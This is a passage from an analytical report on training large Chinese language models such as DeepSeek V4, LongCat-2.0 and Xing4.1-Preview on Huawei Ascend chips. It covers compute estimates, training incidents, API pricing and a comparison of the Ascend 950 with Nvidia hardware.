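Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate the computation at about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They assume an MFU of 30%, taken from Pangu Ultra MoE, and that the chips did productive work 40% to 75% of the time, which gives about 1.7 million accelerator-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips. Meituan's account is therefore plausible, but the estimate cannot show how efficient the run was, because it assumes the efficiency.

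The phrase "millions of accelerator-days" allows a rough estimate of how much of the chips' capacity the training used. At full speed, two million accelerator-days at 0.39 PFLOPS per chip would provide 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model needed about 15% of that, or a smaller share if the run used more accelerator-days. The other 85% would include both slow calculation and lost time.

#### How good the model is

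On SWE-bench Pro, a test of making changes to real software, LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5%, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (58.6%) but well behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (69.2%). On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 88.9%, against 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meituan tested its own model and took the rivals' scores from their developers' reports. Independent benchmarks place LongCat-2.0 lower, near Nemotron 3 Ultra and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham.

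### The Shenzhen post-training of V4-Pro

In June 2026, the Shenzhen government announced the post-training of V4-Pro on 910Cs. DeepSeek did not run this work. Feng lists the participants as Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. They used the weights that DeepSeek had published in April.

The government's statement, relayed in 金融界's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (2026), reports an MFU of more than 30% and a 14% gain in the efficiency of important kernels. The team did no pre-training, so the statement goes too far in concluding that Chinese chips can now handle the training of top models. The MFU is more useful evidence. At that utilization, 910Cs could make reasonable progress in pre-training a model of V4-Pro's design if the cluster kept running for long enough.

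### Newer runs, July to December 2026

Huawei released another of its own models, openPangu-2.0-Pro, on 31 July 2026. The model has 505 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active, and Huawei trained it on Ascend with about 34 trillion tokens, according to 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026). That is about as many tokens as V4-Pro used, but with fewer active parameters, training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over a third of V4-Pro's total. Yu Chengdong, a Huawei executive, had promised in June to make Pangu the best model in the world. 智东西 reports that openPangu-2.0-Pro still trailed the leading models on complex software engineering, and that Huawei's technical report didn't compare it with other companies' models.

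In September Huawei also published the code for pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of the openPangu-2.0 models, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026). Other teams no longer have to write all of this code for Ascend themselves.

*HyperParallel-FSDP* tested a model of the same total size on 384 910Cs and reached an MFU of 19.1%. The chips spent 65.1% of each step computing and 31.4% waiting for communication, mostly between experts. The cluster processed tokens at a rate of 36.4 billion a day, so 34 trillion would have taken it about two and a half years. The figures come from 21 steps, so they don't show whether the cluster could sustain that speed over a long run.

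#### China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview

China Telecom's is the best documented of the newer runs. Its Xing4.1-Preview of November 2026 has 285 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active, and was trained entirely on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026).

Like Huawei, China Telecom designed its model to suit the chip. The 910C is fast at matrix multiplication but relatively slow at simpler operations and at reading memory. The team compared a model with 60 layers and narrow experts to one with 45 layers and wider experts, and the second trained about 10% faster. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), the technical report, confirms the 45-layer design.

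The team also stopped using the pipeline. Within a superpod, each chip stores part of the weights and fetches the rest over the fast links shortly before it needs them. Each superpod holds a complete copy of the model, so only the update at the end of a step crosses the slower links between superpods. The change raised speed by 16.1%. Reserving CPU cores for the training job added another 5% to 10% at full scale, which confirms Huawei's finding that CPUs can slow down a large cluster.

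In a livestream, the team said that the cluster's availability was more than 96% and that recovery from a fault now takes minutes instead of three hours. It also claimed that efficiency had risen from 60% to 93% of that of Nvidia chips with equal computing power. 量子位 gives no MFU, so the efficiency figures are hard to compare with those from the Pangu runs.

Xing4.1-Preview came joint third for agent tasks in the November ranking of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, with 96.2 points. The leader scored only 0.4 points more, so the test hardly distinguishes the best models. Xing4.1-Preview also came third in programming, ten points ahead of a July version of V4-Flash, DeepSeek's smaller V4 model.

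China Telecom is now training a model with more than a trillion parameters on Ascend, which has been harder than training the 285-billion-parameter one. At one stage the larger model had a lower loss than the smaller one but did worse in tests. The engineers traced this to small differences between the calculations in training and those in inference, which had done no visible harm in the smaller model. They had to match the two layer by layer, to within 8 × 10⁻⁸. Data that had caused no trouble before also produced jumps in the loss. A successful run on Ascend therefore does not guarantee that the same software and data will work for a model several times larger.

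#### Image models

Researchers have also trained image models on Chinese chips. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model that understands and generates images, trained entirely on Ascend chips. Its developers had to rebuild the kernels for the model's experts, and memory per chip was again the tightest limit. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator trained on 224 K100 accelerators from Hygon, another Chinese chip designer. Each K100 has a peak speed of 0.196 PFLOPS, so together they match the peak speed of about 56 910Cs. The run therefore has little bearing on training a large language model.

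### How these runs compare with DeepSeek's task

| Model | Developer | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Accelerators | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, April 2025 | Huawei | 135 billion (all) | 13.2 trillion | 8,192 Ascend | 52% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, May 2025 | Huawei | 718 billion (39 billion) | – | about 6,000 Ascend | 30% |
| LongCat-2.0, June 2026 | Meituan | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | over 35 trillion | over 50,000, unnamed | withheld |
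| openPangu-2.0-Pro, July 2026 | Huawei | 505 billion (18 billion) | 34 trillion | Ascend, number unknown | – |
| Xing4.1-Preview, November 2026 | China Telecom | 285 billion (17 billion) | – | 8,192 Ascend 910C | – |

Pre-training V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the six-operation rule, and Pangu Ultra and LongCat-2.0 each took slightly more. Other teams have therefore already completed runs as large as DeepSeek's latest on Chinese chips. LongCat-2.0 also matches V4-Pro in total parameters. The November report that V5 would be the first top Chinese model pre-trained on Chinese hardware is defensible only because "top" can be read to exclude Pangu Ultra and LongCat-2.0.

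This conclusion rests on the developers' own accounts. Anyone can download LongCat-2.0 and test its quality, but no one can tell from the weights which chips were used to train it or how often the run failed. China Telecom and Huawei have published enough detail for other teams to try to reproduce their methods, which makes their accounts easier to check than Meituan's.

None of these models was among the most capable when it came out. The chips are not necessarily the reason, since quality also depends on the data, the design and the post-training. But slow hardware can hurt quality indirectly, because a laboratory that needs most of its chips for the final training run can try fewer ideas beforehand. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the final run may take a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a new model, with the rest going to smaller trial models, tests of data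 and post-training.

The runs also provide little evidence about training in FP8 or on the Ascend 950, both of which DeepSeek would probably want to do. The 910B and 910C lack FP8 circuits, so runs on those chips could not test FP8 training at full speed. None of these developers is known to have pre-trained a large model on the Ascend 950, the chip that DeepSeek reportedly intends to use.

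## April 2026: DeepSeek V4 and the chips used to train it

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, eight months after the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train R2 on Ascend chips. V5 will presumably build on V4, so V4's design is the best available guide to what an Ascend cluster would have to run. DeepSeek has not disclosed which chips it used to pre-train V4.

The model comes in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. DeepSeek trained Flash on 32 trillion tokens and Pro on 33 trillion. At six operations per active parameter per token, Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a quarter of Pro's total. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the company estimates that Pro was three to six months behind the best models of the time in reasoning.

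The training text consisted of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents, especially scientific papers and technical reports. DeepSeek removed web pages that software had generated in bulk, because training on such text can make a model worse. Late in pre-training it added examples of agent work, in which a model completes a task in many steps. The length of the texts increased from about 4,000 tokens to a million during training. Training on 33 trillion tokens takes about 350,000 steps at the largest batch size, 94.4 million tokens.

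### Savings in memory and communication

To generate each new token, a model uses numbers it has stored for the earlier tokens, called the KV cache. In a long text this cache fills the chip's memory. V4 shrinks it with two kinds of attention layer, which alternate through most of the model. One kind merges the entries of every four tokens into one, and a small indexer then selects the 1,024 merged entries (in Pro) most relevant to the new token. The other merges the entries of every 128 tokens into one and uses all the merged entries. Both also keep the last 128 tokens unmerged.

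For a text of a million tokens, the first kind of layer stores about 250,000 merged entries and the second about 7,800. At that length, Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed. The savings mainly help inference and are much smaller for the short texts used at the start of pre-training.

DeepSeek also found a way to hide the traffic between experts. A single kernel divides the experts into small groups. While the chip computes one group, it fetches the tokens for the next and sends off the results of the last. This works if the links can keep up with the arithmetic. Each token sent to an expert requires 6*hd* operations and moves 3*h* bytes, where *h* is the length of the token's list of numbers and *d* is the width of the expert (3,072 in Pro). If *C* is the chip's peak speed and *B* the speed of its links, the traffic stays hidden as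 long as

$$\frac{C}{B} \le \frac{6hd}{3h} = 2d = 6{,}144 \text{ FLOP per byte}$$

A 910C with a peak of 0.78 PFLOPS would therefore need links of about 127 gigabytes per second, or 170 if tokens travelled in 16 bits both ways. Inside a SuperPoD, its links carry about 800 gigabytes per second. Slow links were one of the complaints about Ascend in 2025, but they should not be a problem for V4's experts as long as all the experts sit within one SuperPoD. Because the traffic was hidden, DeepSeek could also drop V3's rule that a token's experts must sit on at most four servers.

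Another change in V4 increases memory use and data traffic. In most language models, each layer adds its output to one running sum. V4 keeps four such sums and mixes them at every layer, using a matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to one. This matrix prevents the mixing from amplifying the numbers as they pass through the layers, a problem that made an earlier version of the method unstable. DeepSeek limited the extra time to 6.7% of a pipeline stage by writing new kernels and recomputing some values.

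DeepSeek's model card lists the pre-trained base models in FP8, with some parts in other formats. In post-training, DeepSeek adapted the experts to FP4, which uses 4 bits per number. The optimiser keeps each weight in 32 bits, and the training software rounds it to FP4, then converts it to FP8 for the calculation. Because the experts hold about 97% of Pro's parameters, storing them in FP4 brings the finished model to less than 0.9 terabytes, compared with 3.2 at 16 bits.

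### Jumps in the loss

During V4's pre-training, the loss spiked repeatedly, and going back to an earlier checkpoint did not prevent further spikes. DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing of tokens to experts seemed to make worse.

DeepSeek found two remedies. It capped certain values inside the experts at 10, and it used a slightly older copy of the model's weights to choose each token's experts. The second remedy slows training by about 20%, so the software uses it only for a while after a jump. DeepSeek acknowledges it does not fully understand why either works.

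If V5's training on Ascend shows similar jumps, DeepSeek's engineers will have to distinguish them from jumps caused by faulty chips or kernels. V4's deterministic kernels would help if DeepSeek can reproduce them on Ascend.

DeepSeek plans to keep only the most essential parts of V4's design in later models, which would leave fewer kernels to write for a new chip. V5 may also differ from V4 in other ways. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, describes V4.1-Flash as a new starting point for scaling up.

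### What DeepSeek has disclosed about the chips

DeepSeek disclosed in V3's technical report that it trained the model on 2,048 H800s. The V4 report does not name the training chips, as the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out. It mentions Ascend only in connection with the kernel that overlaps communication between experts with computation, which DeepSeek tested on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The kernel made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as separate kernels did. DeepSeek published only the CUDA version. The report is first-hand evidence that DeepSeek itself worked with Ascend chips, but the kernel results are for inference, not training.

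Other details suggest that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips. It checked its new kernels bit by bit against handwritten CUDA ones and replaced Nvidia's standard matrix multiplication library with its own throughout. The FP8 number format is stronger evidence, because the 910C has no FP8 circuits and DeepSeek did not expect systems with the Ascend 950, which does, to ship in volume until the second half of 2026. A large FP8 pre-training run that ended before April 2026 therefore almost certainly used Nvidia chips. DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not commented on whether export bans covered them, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026).

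### What Huawei said

On the day of V4's release, Huawei announced that its whole range of Ascend SuperPoDs supported the model. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, lists the A2, A3 and 950 products. The A2 and A3 lines use the 910B and 910C chips. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In*, Huawei's engineers said in a livestream that the support was for inference.

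Outside evidence supports this. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) report in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that only Nvidia's and Huawei's software ran V4 properly on the first day, and that DeepSeek has served part of its own traffic on Huawei chips since then. Only Nvidia's software had worked immediately when V3 and R1 came out. Huawei had a head start with V4 because DeepSeek gave it early access and withheld the model from US chipmakers, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*.

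Huawei also said its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, Baptista of Reuters reported. Some outlets broadened the claim. The Jakarta Post (2026) applied it to V4 in general, and Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek itself had said it used Ascend to train the model.

The claim comes from Huawei, which sells the chips, and DeepSeek's technical report does not confirm it. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham note that Huawei also did not say which stage of training used the chips. Post-training is the most likely stage, because much of it resembles inference. In reinforcement learning, generating answers takes most of the time. To merge its specialist models into one, DeepSeek had the new model write answers and had more than ten specialists compute probabilities for every token, which takes only forward passes. Ascend chips could have done much of this work without computing gradients.

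Soochow Securities (2026), a Chinese broker, reported within days of the release that work to adapt Pro for training on Chinese chips was still under way. If that is right, DeepSeek did not use Ascend chips to pre-train Pro.

### The claim about Blackwell chips

Two months before the release, a senior Trump administration official gave a different account. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, which the US bars from sale to China. The official believed the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia. The model was due within about a week, so it was almost certainly V4, whose release was then delayed.

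The official would not explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek obtained the chips. Arab News, which carried the same story, reported that Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. The official did not distinguish between pre-training and post-training, but the claim only makes sense if it refers to the main training run.

The claim rests on one unnamed official, whose government had an interest in showing that DeepSeek depended on American chips. The Information's December 2025 report on smuggled Blackwells, which relied on other sources, gives it some support. The official also predicted that DeepSeek would publicly credit Huawei's chips with the training, but DeepSeek credited no chips in the technical report, and the claim about Flash came from Huawei.

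V4's use of FP4 does little to support the official's account. Blackwell chips have circuits for FP4 and the older Hopper chips do not, but in training DeepSeek converts FP4 weights to FP8 before calculating with them, and Hopper chips can do that too. DeepSeek probably pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips, but there is much less evidence that they were Blackwells.

### V4-Pro's capacity and price

At the launch, DeepSeek said that a shortage of high-end computing power limited how much V4-Pro traffic it could handle, according to a notice quoted by Eastmoney. The notice was on the page for DeepSeek's API, the service through which other companies' programs use its models. DeepSeek expected to cut Pro's price sharply after Ascend 950 SuperPoDs went on sale in volume in the second half of the year.

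The notice concerns inference. Pro does nearly four times as much arithmetic per token as Flash, and its weights take up more than five times as much memory, so a chip shortage affects it first. At launch, a million output tokens cost $3.48 from Pro and $0.28 from Flash, according to The Decoder. A high price keeps demand within what the chips can serve, and more chips would let DeepSeek lower it.

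Pro's price fell much sooner than that. Within days DeepSeek offered a 75% discount, initially until 5 May, according to Parameter (2026). On 23 May it made the discount permanent, lowering the price of a million output tokens from 24 yuan to 6. DeepSeek did not say whether a better supply of Ascend 950s was the reason, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro* (2026). Better supply is an unlikely reason, since DeepSeek did not expect the SuperPoDs in volume until the second half of the year.

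DeepSeek raised the price again in August, when the new systems were supposed to arrive. With the full release of V4-Pro, it introduced a peak rate of 27 yuan per million output tokens for seven hours of the Chinese working day, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026). The off-peak rate is half that, as DeepSeek (2026) announced.

| V4-Pro, yuan per million output tokens | Price |
|---|---|
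| Launch, 24 April 2026 | 24 |
| Discount, made permanent in May | 6 |
| From 16 August, peak hours | 27 |
| From 16 August, other hours | 13.5 |

The peak rate is 12.5% above the launch price, and the off-peak rate is 44% below it. A customer who buys less than about 78% of its output at peak times pays less than in April, but far more than in June. The August release was a better model than the preview, which may explain part of the increase. But a company with spare chips has little reason to charge double during office hours, so DeepSeek probably still lacked capacity at those times.

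### What serving V4 on Ascend leaves untested

V4 made DeepSeek less dependent on Nvidia for inference. DeepSeek's founder reportedly described the company's fleet of Ascend chips to investors. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think this fleet could handle DeepSeek's current traffic and much of its post-training, but that the company still keeps Nvidia chips for its most important training runs.

Several of the hardest parts of V4's software run only during training. One is the backward pass through the attention layers. Many tokens draw on the same merged entry, so the chip has to add up their gradients for that entry. If it adds them in the order they arrive, rounding makes the total slightly different each time. DeepSeek's kernels therefore collect the gradients in separate buffers and add the buffers in a fixed order.

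The optimiser is also used only in training. Muon applies ten rounds of matrix multiplication to the whole gradient of a weight matrix to even out its strength in different directions. A simpler optimiser can update each weight separately, so engineers can divide a matrix among chips at any point. Because Muon needs the complete matrix, DeepSeek had to write a new scheme for dividing the work. One of the two remedies for jumps in the loss, choosing experts with an older copy of the weights, is also used only in training.

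Serving and pre-training also use different number formats. A chip that serves V4 reads finished expert weights in FP4. In pre-training, the weights change at every step, and the chip has to compute accurate gradients in FP8 over some 350,000 steps. The Shenzhen team ran backward passes and weight updates for V4-Pro on 910Cs, but those chips lack FP8 circuits, and the team started from weights that DeepSeek had already trained.

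## The Ascend 950 chip and the systems built from it

The Ascend 950 is Huawei's first AI chip with circuits for FP8, the format DeepSeek uses for most of the arithmetic in pre-training. Huawei sells it in two variants, the 950PR and the 950DT, which share a compute die but have different memory. Both peak at 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists 128 gigabytes of memory at 1.6 terabytes per second for the 950PR, and 144 gigabytes at 4 terabytes per second for the 950DT. Xu assigned the 950PR to processing prompts and to recommendation systems, and the 950DT to generating answers and to training.

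### Why memory speed separates the variants

A chip has to fetch a weight from memory before it can multiply with it. In FP8 a weight takes one byte, and each token that uses the weight needs two operations. If *n* tokens share one fetch, the chip performs 2*n* operations per byte. With a peak speed *C* and a memory speed *M*, the arithmetic units stay busy only if

$$n \ge \frac{C}{2M}$$

This works out at about 313 tokens for the 950PR and 125 for the 950DT.

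When a model processes a prompt, thousands of tokens go through each matrix together, so both variants can run near their peak and faster memory adds little. When it generates a response, it produces one token at a time for each user. If each fetch of weights from memory serves 50 users, the chip performs 100 operations per byte, which limits the 950PR to 16% of its peak and the 950DT to 40%. Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches because each expert processes only some of the tokens. V4-Pro uses about 3% of its weights for any one token, so the batch size needed to reach peak rises to roughly 10,000 tokens on the 950PR and 4,000 on the 950DT.

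Pre-training has plenty of tokens, and its large matrix multiplications would run well on either variant. Nvidia's H100, which many companies have used to train models, needs almost as many operations per byte as the 950PR to be fully used.

The 950DT's advantage is in the rest of the training step. Operations such as normalising a layer's numbers do little arithmetic on each byte they read, so memory speed determines how long they take. In the Shenzhen team's profile of V4-Pro on 910C chips, the sparse-attention kernels took about a quarter of the computing time and mostly waited for data. According to Epoch AI, the 910C's memory is twice as fast as the 950PR's. If memory speed alone limited those kernels, they would take twice as long on a 950PR as on a 910C, and a fifth less time on a 950DT. All else equal, the computing part of a step would then take about 30% longer on the 950PR than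 on the 950DT.

The 950DT would therefore be the chip to use for a pre-training run, and DeepSeek's reported plans fit this. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) cites a September Bloomberg report that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

Xu said both kinds of memory were HBM that Huawei designed, called HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT. Epoch AI doubts that the 950PR uses HBM, because the memory modules in a purported photograph of the chip sit too far from the compute dies. It thinks they are closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory common in phones and laptops. Using such memory would have let Huawei start producing the 950PR while HBM was scarce.

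### Inside the chip

The most detailed outside measurements come from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) tested a 950PR with 28 matrix cores and 56 vector cores. The vector cores handle simpler work.

Shan and Patel checked the number of vector cores by timing memory reads. They ran copies of a small program in which each read gives the address of the next, so the chip cannot fetch data in advance. The measured time was about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 copies and 182 with 56. It jumped to 391 nanoseconds with 64 copies, which suggests that only 56 could run at once and the other eight had to wait for a second round. When they repeated the test from every core, the timings fell into two groups, one for each of the chip's two dies.

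Training software can treat the 910C's two dies as separate devices. Huawei's management software listed the 950PR that Shan and Patel tested as a single device with 128 gigabytes of memory. A single device is simpler to program, but a core may still reach some memory addresses faster than others.

Huawei made the 950's dies smaller than the 910C's. Epoch AI estimates that they are about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665, and thinks Huawei wanted to improve yield, the share of dies that work. If a wafer has an average of one random defect per 500 square millimetres, a simple model predicts that 45% of the smaller dies have no defect, compared with 26% of the larger ones. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature.

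Smaller dies have room for fewer cores, and the 910C has 48 matrix cores in total. The 950's gain in training speed over the 910C therefore depends on FP8. Xu gave no BF16 speed for the 950, but chips usually run BF16 at half their FP8 speed, which would be 0.5 PFLOPS for the 950. The 910C reaches about 0.78 PFLOPS in BF16. If numerical problems forced DeepSeek to train all of V5 in BF16, a 950DT would probably do less arithmetic per second than a 910C.

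#### Vector work and scattered data

Huawei also changed the balance between the two kinds of core. Huawei's slide deck *AI Full Stack Redefined* shows the matrix units' share of the Ascend design shrinking from 90% to 70% and then 50%, but doesn't name the chips. The tested 950PR still has two vector cores for every matrix core, like the 910C, so any increase in vector speed must come from more capable cores. China Telecom found the 910C slow at vector operations when it trained Xing4.1-Preview, so the change addresses a known weakness.

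The 950 can also read memory in pieces of 128 bytes, where earlier Ascend chips read 512. A kernel that needs 128 bytes from one address and 128 from another no longer has to fetch four times as much data as it uses. This should help sparse attention, whose entries are scattered through memory. The vector cores can still apply one instruction to a long block of numbers, but they can now also run many small threads that each use their own addresses, as Nvidia's GPUs do. Programmers who know CUDA should therefore find the 950 more familiar than its predecessors.

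#### Number formats

The 950 supports ordinary FP8. It also supports MXFP8, which lets the hardware apply the kind of scale factors that DeepSeek adopted with V3.1, and MXFP4, the 4-bit counterpart of MXFP8.

Huawei added its own 8-bit format, HiF8, and Xu said its precision was close to that of 16-bit numbers. That cannot be literally true, since 8 bits can represent at most 256 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. Xu may have meant that models lose little quality when they use HiF8. DeepSeek has less reason to choose it, because it has already trained very large models in FP8 and would have to repeat much of its testing for HiF8.

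#### Chips of several grades

Some buyers may get a different version of the chip from the one Huawei announced. Shan and Patel found many versions of the 950PR and 950DT with different core counts, cache sizes and memory stack heights, though they think some exist only for testing or in simulation. Only a fraction of the compute dies and memory stacks meet the target specification, so Huawei sorts both into grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker dies, whereas Nvidia sorts only the compute dies.

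This lets Huawei sell parts that it would otherwise throw away, but it complicates large training runs, because slow chips delay the rest unless engineers give them less work. DeepSeek would want thousands of chips of the same grade. Epoch AI assumes in its production estimate that most 950DTs made in 2026 have 96 gigabytes of memory, a third less than the announced 144. A model that fills the memory of 100 chips as announced would need 150 of the 96-gigabyte chips.

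### The Atlas 950 SuperPoD

Xu has acknowledged that a single Ascend chip lags behind Nvidia's but is confident that Huawei can compete by linking many chips, according to Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (2026). The system for the 950DT is the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. As Xu described it in 2025, the full version has 8,192 chips and a peak of 8 EFLOPS in FP8. Its 128 computing cabinets and 32 communication cabinets take up 1,000 square metres.

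Huawei's UnifiedBus interconnect joins the chips. Each 950 has links with a total speed of 2 terabytes per second, 2.5 times the 910C's. All the memory in the system shares one set of addresses, so a chip can read another chip's memory directly. In a conventional cluster, chips in different servers exchange data through network cards and switches at a tenth of this speed or less.

The version that Huawei launched in July 2026 is much smaller. *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (Jin, 2026) describes a system of 1,024 chips with 1 EFLOPS in FP8, which customers can expand to 8,192 chips. It also repeats Huawei's claim that the SuperPoD has 6.7 times the computing power of the NVL144, a forthcoming Nvidia rack, but Xu made that claim about the full 8,192-chip system. The claim implies about 1.2 EFLOPS for the Nvidia rack, so the 1,024-chip version is slightly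 slower.

The smaller version has 256 terabytes of addressable memory, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026), but its 1,024 chips, with 144 gigabytes each, account for only 147 terabytes. The rest is probably ordinary memory attached to the system's CPUs. Huawei says UnifiedBus lets the accelerators use such memory for intermediate results, which would reduce the HBM each chip needs in training. This memory is much slower than HBM, so it suits data the chips will not need again for a while.

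Huawei has given several figures for the communication delay between chips. In 2025 Xu said that existing technology had a delay of about 3 microseconds between cabinets, which was too slow for the new SuperPoDs, and that Huawei had reached 2.1 microseconds. Jin nevertheless gives 3 microseconds for the system launched in July. *Huawei unveils new UnifiedBus computing architecture for SuperPoDs and clusters* (Baldock, 2026), which carries a Huawei press release, gives 2 microseconds, down from 7 in traditional systems. The difference matters more for inference, which sends many small messages, than for training. At 1 terabyte per second, a 100-megabyte block of gradients takes 100 microseconds to send, so one more microsecond adds about 1%.

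Huawei also offers smaller systems, including the Atlas 850, an air-cooled server with eight chips. Customers can link up to 128 of these servers. Xu also announced a "SuperCluster" that joins 64 full SuperPoDs, with more than 520,000 chips in total, over a slower Ethernet network.

### What a large system gains

Mixture-of-experts models benefit most from fast links across many chips, because of the traffic between experts. DeepSeek says computation can hide this traffic in V4-Pro if the chip performs at most 6,144 operations for every byte its links can carry. A 950DT running at its FP8 peak would therefore need about 163 gigabytes per second in each direction. If Huawei's figure of 2 terabytes per second counts both directions, as is usual, the chip has about six times the bandwidth it needs.

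Nvidia's B300 computes 4.5 times as fast as the 950DT in FP8, so it needs about 730 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. It has 900 to chips in its own 72-chip rack but only about 100 to chips outside it, so engineers have to keep each group of experts within one rack. With 950DTs, they can spread a group over 1,024 chips or more.

A large system can also hold a whole model in memory during training. Each parameter needs perhaps 12 bytes for the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's values, so V4-Pro would need about 19 terabytes, plus space for intermediate results. A rack of 72 B300s has about 21 terabytes, which is barely enough, so engineers would normally divide the layers among several racks, which leaves some chips idle at times. A SuperPoD of 1,024 950DTs has 147 terabytes. DeepSeek could keep complete copies of the model inside each SuperPoD and use the slower network only to average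 gradients, as China Telecom did with 910Cs.

This makes the software simpler and reduces waiting, but pipelines work well on Nvidia's hardware, so a SuperPoD's size is an advantage in only part of the job. Going from 1,024 chips to 8,192 would also help less than going from 72 to 1,024, at least for a model of V4-Pro's size. The larger system would be much more useful for a model with 10 trillion parameters, which would need about 120 terabytes of memory, not counting intermediate results.

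In the press release that Baldock carries, Huawei claims that models use as little as 20% of the computing capacity of a traditional cluster with 100,000 NPUs. Huawei does not specify the model or the network and uses the figure to advertise UnifiedBus, so the figure is a poor basis for estimating how much a SuperPoD would save DeepSeek.

### The cost in power and optical links

Copper cables are cheap and reliable, but at these speeds they can join at most two cabinets, according to Xu. The full SuperPoD therefore uses optical links between all its cabinets. Each end of an optical cable needs a module to convert between electrical signals and light, and these modules use power and can fail.

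TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives Huawei's figures for a system of 4,096 next-generation chips, in which new optical units close to the processors replace 40,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. This works out to about ten modules replaced per chip and 14 watts saved per module. The 950's links are nearly as fast, so a full SuperPoD of 8,192 chips would need more than 70,000 conventional modules, which would draw at least a megawatt. Nvidia avoids most of this hardware and power use inside its 72-chip rack, where the distances are short enough for copper.

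With so many modules, failures are frequent even if each module is reliable. If each module fails on average once in 100 years, a system with 70,000 modules has a failure about every 12.5 hours. Huawei designed UnifiedBus to detect a fault in about 100 nanoseconds and switch to another optical path without interrupting training. For larger faults, a presentation by Huawei (2025) at the Hot Chips conference describes spare machines that take over the work of a failed one. Huawei claims that the time between failures rises a hundredfold. These figures are design claims published before the 950 went into service, not results from a long training run.

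The chips use a lot of power even when idle. The 950PR that Shan and Patel tested drew about 203 watts. At that rate, 8,192 idle chips would draw 1.7 megawatts, so time spent waiting for data or recovering from a fault wastes a lot of electricity in addition to the lost work.

### The 950DT compared with Nvidia's chips

The B300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's. The figures below are theoretical peaks from Xu, Epoch AI and Nvidia's data sheets. Xu gave no power figure for the 950DT.

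| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 arithmetic | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 4.5 PFLOPS |
| FP4 arithmetic | 2 PFLOPS | no FP4 circuits | 13.5 PFLOPS |
| Memory | 144 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed | 4 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Links, both directions | 2 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Maximum power | – | 700 W | 1,100–1,400 W, depending on the system |

The 950DT is weakest in arithmetic, at half the speed of the H100. It has more memory than the H100 and slightly faster access to it, and its links to other chips are faster than even the B300's. Its ratio of link speed to arithmetic speed is five times the B300's. This should help it reach a larger share of its peak speed in work that involves a lot of communication, though weak software could cancel that advantage.

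Epoch AI estimates a nearly sevenfold gap between the 950 and the B300, based on FP4 performance. FP8 is the better measure for DeepSeek's training, and at FP8 the gap is 4.5-fold.

The B300's advantage over the 950DT narrows further when price is included. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, which would give the B300 a little over twice as much FP8 arithmetic per dollar and the same memory speed per dollar. These prices leave out the network and electricity, both of which cost more when a run needs more chips. DeepSeek cannot legally buy the B300, so the comparison is more useful as a measure of its disadvantage against American competitors than as a description of a choice between suppliers.

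### When the chips shipped

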